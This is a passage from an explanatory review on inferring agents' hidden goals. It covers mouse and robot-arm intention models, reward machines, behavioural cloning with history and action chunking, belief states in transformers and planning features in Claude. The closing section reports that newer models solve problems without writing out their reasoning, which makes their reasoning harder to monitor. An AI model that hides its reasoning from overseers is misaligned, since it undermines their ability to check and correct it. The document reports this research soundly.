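PRISM also had the best result on the 238 labyrinth recordings. Its held-out log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability it gave each action, was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the version of SWIRL whose reward includes one previous state. In natural logarithms, this means PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 0.52, while SWIRL gave it about 0.48.

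These scores may not measure the same thing. SWIRL uses only the earlier part of the recording to weigh the intentions before it scores an action. In PRISM, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse took at that step. If the score uses the network's output for the same step, as the model's equations suggest, the network was given the action it is scored on predicting.

Suppose a model of the corridor agent has one policy that always goes right and another that always goes left, and a network assigns each move to whichever policy matches it. This model would give every move a probability of 1, even in new recordings, because it sees each move before choosing the policy. An observer who had to predict the next move from the agent's whole history would still have 0.56 bits of uncertainty on average. The model would therefore fit the moves perfectly without learning anything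 about the agent's goals. In the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid changes of intention, which limits this kind of fitting, but they used no such penalty in the grid or with the robot arm.

For the robot arm, the researchers used recordings from BridgeData V2, in which people control an arm by hand to move objects. A pretrained network summarised each camera image, and the researchers grouped these summaries into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the unlabelled recordings into phases that the researchers named approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. Similar phases appeared across different objects and settings.

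The phases are plausible, but they may not all be goals. Closing the gripper is an action, so a network that reads the actions could find the grasping phase without inferring what the operator wanted. Grouping the images also discards detail. A network with memory can recover some of that detail, which would improve its predictions even if the operator's intentions never changed.

The held-out score doesn't settle how many intentions there are either. It kept rising up to the largest number that Sheng and colleagues tried:

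| Number of intentions | Labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Ke and colleagues chose three goals for the labyrinth because the task had two obvious goals and the third could be exploration, and because they judged that the score levelled off from four. They chose four for the robot arm because larger numbers split the recordings into pieces too short to name. When they allowed a fourth mode in the labyrinth, SWIRL mainly split exploration into two modes with similar rewards. Choosing the number this way is reasonable for producing a readable summary, but the number of goals is then the analyst's choice, not a discovery about the mouse.

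Sheng and colleagues also tried a version of PRISM in which the probability of each intention depended explicitly on the previous one. In preliminary tests, its log-likelihood was similar, but its reward maps were harder to interpret. Two models can therefore predict the same recordings about equally well but yield different estimates of the agent's rewards.

### Several goals, or one reward with a memory?

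The corridor agent's behaviour has at least three explanations:

- It has two intentions, and switches between them at the ends.
- It has one lasting goal, with a reward for reaching whichever end it did not visit last.
- Food appears at one end each time the agent visits the other, and the observer didn't record the food.

In each case, the agent's choices depend on its cell and one extra bit. The bit represents the current intention in the first case, the memory in the reward in the second and the location of the food in the third. With suitable rewards, the probability of each move is the same in all three cases, so no amount of recording in the same corridor would distinguish them.

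The labyrinth has the same ambiguity. A mouse that leaves the water port after drinking may have changed its goal, or may have a single goal whose reward depends on when it last drank. The port's 90-second delay is also a hidden state if the recording doesn't include it. SWIRL includes both goal switching and a reward that depends on the past, so either can account for behaviour that might be due to the other.

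Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, study how much an observer can learn about a reward that depends on what the agent has already done. They represent the reward as a reward machine, a diagram whose nodes track progress through the task. For example, a robot that must patrol rooms A, B, C and D in order needs four nodes, one for each room it might have to visit next. The observer sees which room the robot is in but not which node is active. If the robot acts differently in the same position after two different sequences of rooms, those sequences must lead to different nodes.

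This method provably finds a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one, provided that the observer knows the robot's policy after every sequence up to a certain length. A sufficient length is the number of states times the square of the largest number of nodes allowed. For the patrol, this is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but sequences of six were enough in practice. The method recovered the true structure, apart from the names of the nodes.

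In another example, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, while avoiding a third. Success brought a reward of 1 at every later step. Passing through the forbidden arrangement brought a single reward of 0.2 and nothing afterwards. Once either had happened, nothing the robot did could change its reward, so it moved at random in both cases. Shehab and colleagues found more than 1,000 four-node structures that fitted this behaviour. A three-node structure also fitted, although the true machine had four nodes, because the robot's behaviour didn't show whether it had succeeded or failed.

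An experiment could distinguish an agent that switches goals from one that has a single reward that depends on memory. The observer could offer two equally short routes to cell 5, one of which opens a shorter way back. An agent with a single reward for alternating between the ends plans for the return trip, so it should prefer that route. An agent that switches goals, as these models define it, ignores the return trip until it reaches the end.

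### Learning options instead of rewards

An observer can also learn the options without inferring what reward they serve. This avoids the problem that different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and it doesn't assume that the agent plans well. Neuroscientists already use models of this kind, in which the agent switches between hidden modes and each mode directly gives the probability of the next movement.

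In the empty arena, SWIRL predicted held-out behaviour better than these models. But each action there was the choice of the next movement, and Ke and colleagues show that in such a setting, SWIRL without memory in the reward is equivalent to a model without rewards. Since the two can represent the same behaviour, the advantage of the memoryless versions probably comes from how the researchers fitted the models and doesn't show that the mice were maximising a reward.

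Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, also learn behaviour first, but they don't divide it into separate options. They learn a set of motifs φ(s, a) from the effects of actions, and then combine them:

Q(s, a) = Σ_j φ_j(s, a) u_j(t).

The weights u_j(t) can change gradually, and several motifs can be active at once. A mouse grooming its side, for instance, may combine a grooming motif with a turning one. A model that allows only one active option at a time would need a separate option for this combination. If states and actions are finite in number, the observer can calculate a reward afterwards by subtracting the value of future steps from Q. This reward depends on the same assumptions about planning and discounting as any other inferred reward.

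Options learned in one place may be useless in another, because their policies refer to particular states. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) instead describes states by what the agent can expect to happen next, rather than by where it is. An option for unlocking a door can then apply to doors the agent has never seen. In the paper's experiments, agents that had learned such options from demonstrations learned new tasks considerably faster.

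An observer can use an inferred reward to predict behaviour that was never recorded. Suppose someone opens a door that leads from cell 2 of the corridor straight to cell 5. The recorded policy of option R gives no probability for using the door, because the agent never had that choice. The reward inferred from the moves under R predicts that an agent heading right will be four times as likely to take the door as to step into cell 3. If the agent does each equally often, then either the inferred reward or the assumption that the agent plans was wrong.

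## Where does a trained neural network keep its current goal?

A neural network has no separate place for a current goal unless its designers add one. If it receives only the current state, it can't keep track of a goal. A network that learns to predict an agent's next move from a longer sequence tends to develop internal activity that tracks the agent's goal. Researchers have found such activity in small networks and used it to change where simulated agents go. In language models, the text may contain part of the plan, and the rest may exist only in the network's activity.

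### Robots that copy people

In behavioural cloning, a person operates a robot and a network learns to output the same actions. The simplest version gives the network only the current observation, usually camera images and joint positions. But a person reaches for an object, grasps it, carries it and puts it down, and the robot's arm can be in the same position during more than one of these phases. As *ReCAT* (2026) points out, similar observations can require different actions depending on what happened before.

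The network's behaviour in such a position depends on how it represents actions. Suppose it learns from recordings of the five-cell corridor, where a move to the right counts as +1 and a move to the left as −1. For each cell, it outputs the number that minimises the average squared error, which is the mean of the moves recorded there. In cell 3, the demonstrator goes left and right equally often, so the mean is 0 and the robot stands still. In cell 2, the mean is only 0.08. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) describes the general problem that standard methods usually assume one strongly preferred action, while people's demonstrations often contain several.

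A network that outputs action probabilities can avoid standing still by sampling an action. But it samples again at every step, so it often turns back, like the memoryless agent that took 16.1 steps on average to cross the corridor, while the demonstrator took 5.8.

Pauses cause a similar problem. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati and colleagues examine recordings of people using a robot arm to open a drawer. The operators stop for several steps when they reach the handle, perhaps to check the grip, and then pull. The scene barely changes during the pause, so a network that receives only the current observation can't tell how long the arm has been waiting. Suppose the operator always waits ten steps and the network learns to pull with probability 1/10 at each step. The network will pull within the first three steps 27% of the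 time and will still be waiting after twenty steps 12% of the time.

### Past observations as input

The obvious remedy is to give the network more of the history. In the corridor, a network that receives both the previous and current cells and learns the right probabilities crosses in 8.7 steps on average. With the full history, it would match the demonstrator's average of 5.8.

Each extra time step multiplies the number of possible histories, so learning the right probabilities takes a lot of data. *Workspace Models* (2026) describes simply using raw history as infeasible for robots because recordings are scarce.

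The network may also use the past in the wrong way. *Workspace Models* mentions two such failures from earlier research: causal confusion, where a network bases its actions on the wrong cues, and copycat behaviour, where it repeats previous actions. Suppose an arm stays still for 100 steps until someone puts down a cup, and then moves for 100 steps. A network that always repeats the previous action would correctly predict 198 of the 199 actions after the first, but if it controlled the arm, the arm would never start moving.

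Copying is hard to rule out when the demonstrator has options, because the last action is evidence about the active option. In a recording of the corridor, a move to the right suggests that the demonstrator has selected option R. But once the network is in control, the past actions are its own, and a move to the right may only be the result of an earlier mistake.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of input on a two-armed robot, using tasks that require memory. In one, the robot searches six drawers for a key. In another, it puts two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and then presses a button. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

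| Task | Current observation | Past observations | Past observations, with extra training to predict past actions | Selected key moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Replacing a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Stacking puzzle | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14% | 13% | 32% | 54% |

Without memory, the robot repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer, or pressed the button after one handful. With raw history, it instead sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration, or tried to grasp again after it had already succeeded.

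The most successful method uses a separate vision-language model to pick out events such as a drawer opening. The network then receives only the images from those moments and the current observation. Many different histories reduce to the same few images, so the network's own runs look more like the demonstrations. However, someone has to specify which events matter, and the vision-language model takes three to five seconds to respond.

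Sobol Mark and colleagues also trained a network directly to track its progress in a simulated task where a robot enters a seven-digit password. The extra training taught the network to output how many buttons the robot had pressed, and it improved the network's accuracy on new recordings of experts. On the network's own runs, however, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. A network can therefore represent progress correctly while the behaviour resembles its training data, but stop doing so when its own mistakes lead to situations unlike that data.

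Much of the difficulty with using raw history comes from a lack of data. On the mug task, raw history worked as well as key moments once there were enough demonstrations. *ReCAT* instead replaces the growing history with a compact memory that the network updates at each step.

### Several actions at once

Another remedy is action chunking, in which the network predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and the robot carries out some or all of it before the network predicts again. Two systems from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, introduced the method in its current form, and most large robot-learning projects now use it. A chunk is like a short option that runs for a fixed number of steps without responding to changes in the state.

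When a network predicts actions in chunks, the robot can't respond to a surprise until the next prediction, and nothing carries the goal over from one chunk to the next. All the networks in the comparison by Sobol Mark and colleagues predicted 50 actions at a time, or one second of movement, but this didn't help a robot without memory remember which drawers it had searched. Long chunks did make raw history safer to use. When the researchers moved from expert recordings to the network's own runs, errors in reading progress from its internal activity rose 2.9-fold with chunks of 50 and 7.2-fold with chunks of 10.

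Lazzati and colleagues tested whether chunking works because it makes the robot commit to a course of action. They compared chunking with policies that choose one action at a time from an old observation. The table gives success rates on two collections of simulated tasks, Libero and Robomimic, for which people had recorded demonstrations.

| Tasks | Current observation, one action | Current observation, several actions | Old observation, one action | Observation of random age, one action |
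|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero, acting on an old observation worked about as well as chunking, even though the robot made a new choice at every step. On Robomimic, it did worse than chunking. Another experiment used a network with 20-step chunks, which had learned to predict each action from observations of 20 different ages. At every step, the robot picked one of those ages at random and took the action predicted from the observation of that age. This came close to chunking or beat it on every task, including three with a real arm.

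Lazzati and colleagues give three reasons for these results:

- Old observations help with timing. If the operator pauses for ten steps at a drawer, an image from before the pause shows when the arm arrived, and so when it should pull. Across Libero-90, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted people's actions better than the current one. That would be impossible if people chose each action from the current observation alone.
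- Old observations come from before the robot's latest mistakes. In a deterministic world with smooth dynamics, the researchers prove that small errors can grow in proportion to 2ᴴ over H steps if the network uses the current state. With chunks or delays of k steps, the bound is proportional to (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and k = 10, these factors are about 10³⁰ and 10¹⁰.
- Predictions from observations of different ages have different errors, so using many of them makes the robot more reliable.

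How much chunking helped on each task had little correlation with how non-Markov the operators' behaviour was. An observer therefore can't infer from the success of chunking that the demonstrator had persistent intentions. Committing to a sequence did matter when the robot took 50 to 60 actions per second. A person can't make that many separate decisions, so neighbouring actions probably belong to the same decision.

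### A variable for the current skill

Designers can also add a variable z for the current skill. The network then chooses each action with probability π(a | s, z), and z stays the same until a stopping rule changes it. A skill defined this way is an option, so the commitment can last as long as necessary. But training requires values of z, which most recordings don't include.

One solution is to have demonstrators record their own options. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) asked people to play a capture-the-flag game between boats by selecting an option such as "attack" or "defend" at every step, while ready-made routines steered. They report that learning from these choices took fewer demonstrations than learning from low-level actions. But someone has to write the list of options and their routines in advance. The learned policy also selects an option at every step from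 the current state alone, so nothing makes it keep the same option from one step to the next. In a state where some players chose "attack" and others chose "defend", the boat could alternate between the two.

Without such labels, the network has to learn both the skills and when to switch between them, much as PRISM did when it divided recordings of a robot arm into phases. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, tried this with simulated agents that visit coloured locations in a given order. When they trained the skill variable and the action network together, most settings produced a single switch at the start, so one "skill" covered the whole recording. This was probably because a network with access to the history can infer the current subgoal without the skill variable. The method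 worked when they trained the action network first and then added the skill variable, which suggests that the network had already learned something about subgoals.

### Why predicting a sequence favours tracking the goal

Networks usually learn to predict sequences by minimising cross-entropy. In the corridor, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.77 bits per step for a network that receives only the current cell, and 0.56 bits for one that receives the whole history. To reach 0.56 bits, the network's output has to depend on which end the agent visited last, but the training data doesn't need to label the agent's options.

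The same argument applies to any hierarchical agent, because the best prediction of its next action depends on both the state and the belief over options. If two histories end in the same state but lead to different predictions, the network's activity must differ between them.

The argument doesn't show that the network must represent the whole belief, because two different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sequence that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After 0, 1, the random digit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 1, 0, because the observer can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. The digit after that is certain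 to be 0 in the first case, but has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second.

A recurrent network has to carry this difference in its memory, or it will predict badly one step later. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can look back at the whole earlier sequence at every step, so it could ignore the difference until it mattered and then work it out. We therefore need experiments to find out whether transformers represent the whole belief.

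### Beliefs inside transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. They could calculate the correct belief about the hidden state after every sequence, using the same kind of update as in the corridor. For a hierarchical agent, each hidden state would consist of a state and an active option.

The researchers then looked for these beliefs in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that best matched the correct probabilities. One of their hidden Markov models has three hidden states and three symbols, and its possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Regression on the 64 numbers in the final layer reproduced this fractal closely.

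A flexible enough method might find a pattern that isn't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in the 80% of inputs they had left out of the regression. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

A second hidden Markov model produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. There are 36 possible beliefs about its hidden state, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that don't affect the next prediction. These were spread over several layers, and the final layer alone didn't contain them all.

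These sequences didn't come from agents with goals. The regressions also show that information about the belief is present, but not that the network uses it to make predictions.

### Subgoals that researchers can switch on

Kobayashi and colleagues tested both points. Their agents either moved through a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot, which needed a command for each joint. The researchers trained a transformer on recordings from the grid and another kind of sequence model on recordings from the robot. The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards or subgoal labels.

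After training the transformer, the researchers fitted linear classifiers to read the agent's current subgoal from the residual stream. The classifiers assigned increasing probability to the correct subgoal as the agent moved towards it, as a belief over options should. They worked well from the fourth of the six layers onwards.

To test whether this activity could control behaviour, the researchers learned a matrix U for each subgoal and added Ue to the activity e in one layer, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. By switching these changes on in the right order, they got the agents to complete new tasks with a high success rate. These tasks had subgoals in new orders and longer sequences than the training data. The classifiers could still identify the subgoal from the last layer, but the changes worked best near the middle of the network, so the best layer for reading a goal is not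 always the best one for changing it.

These tests used the correct subgoal labels. The skill variable that Kobayashi and colleagues added afterwards learned without them. At each step, the program combines the old skill with a proposed new one:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}.

When β is close to 0, the agent keeps its current skill, and when β is close to 1, it switches to the proposal z̃. The gate β therefore works much like an option's stopping rule. It learned to stay near 0 most of the time and jump towards 1 almost exactly when the agent changed subgoal. During this training, the program that proposed new skills had access to the whole recording, including the future, which an observer judging the current subgoal as the agent moves can't see.

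The learned skills also helped with new tasks, in which agents had to complete a long sequence of subgoals for a single reward at the end. When the pretrained network chose one action at a time, its chance of success was about one in a million, and standard reinforcement learning made no progress within a million episodes. An agent that chose among the learned skills reached a high success rate. This agent failed if the researchers forced a new skill at every step or had trained the skills and the action network together.

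The results are strong evidence that a network can learn usable subgoals just by predicting actions. But Kobayashi and colleagues built the tasks out of distinct subgoals, and they caution that the method still has to be tried on larger models and more realistic tasks.

### Written plans

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent built on such a model produces its plans, comments and commands as tokens, and receives the results of its commands as more text.

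Suppose a coding agent writes down a plan to reproduce a bug, add a test, fix the bug and run all the tests. It opens the same file once to reproduce the bug and again to fix it. An observer who records only the latest command can't tell whether the agent will read the file or edit it next. The sequence of commands is non-Markov for the same reason as the corridor agent's moves. If the recorded state is the whole text so far, the observer can see which step is active, because the text includes the plan and the finished steps.

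The full text x and the fixed weights determine the probability of each next token. The next text is x plus the new token, so the sequence of texts is Markov. Any sequence becomes Markov if the state includes its whole history, so this doesn't show whether the agent has goals.

A language model has no private memory. A hierarchical agent can choose an option at random and store the choice where an observer can't see it, but a language model's random draws select tokens, which become part of the text. The network may store intermediate results to save time, but it could recalculate them from the same text. Any unwritten goal g is therefore a function of the text x, g = f(x). An observer with the text and the weights could calculate the model's next-token probabilities exactly and still not know what f is.

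This applies only if the observer has all the text that the model receives, including hidden instructions, private reasoning and results from other programs. Some agents also keep notes elsewhere, which the observer has to add to the state. Some use software that shortens old text, in which case the observer has to use the shortened version.

A written plan may also have little effect on what the agent does. The observer can test this by changing only the plan in the text and checking whether the agent's actions change. The experiment that switched off a puzzle-playing agent's plan store was a similar test.

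### Unwritten plans

Some planning doesn't show in the text until the model carries it out. *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an example from one of the researchers who studied Anthropic's model Claude. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To write "An" instead of "A", the model needs some information about the next word.

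In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, planned ahead across a whole line of verse. They built an approximate copy of the network out of units called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. When given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

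Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers tested what they did by changing them:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write a line that led to "habit" instead.
- The planned word also affected earlier words. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which prepared the way for a comparison with a rabbit.
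- Changing the features at the line break affected the final word, but making the same change at other tokens did not.
- In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

The planned word acts like the goal of an option because it influences several later choices. But the model had two candidate words active at the line break, so its activity there was closer to a set of possible goals than to a single active option. The tokens it wrote later could still determine which one it used.

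Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their features may have missed some of the plans. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An observer's failure to find a plan with such a method is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### How reliably can observers read unwritten goals?

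Newer methods are designed to translate internal activity into words. The Jacobian lens, for example, estimates which concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers by measuring how activity there affects later activity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve it with the J++ lens, which groups similar patterns of activity and gives less weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, the J++ lens was better at revealing the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning, though they describe the work as preliminary.

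A list of active concepts doesn't necessarily reveal a goal. "Rabbit" might be active because the model is going to write the word, because it has just read it, or because it is avoiding it. Kobayashi and colleagues knew their agents' correct subgoals, so they could check their readings against them. Nobody knows the correct subgoals for a large language model, so the best available test is usually to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

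The written record is also becoming less complete. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

For this and other reasons, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards tools that can help with safety soon. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, because the model may do more of its thinking without writing it down.
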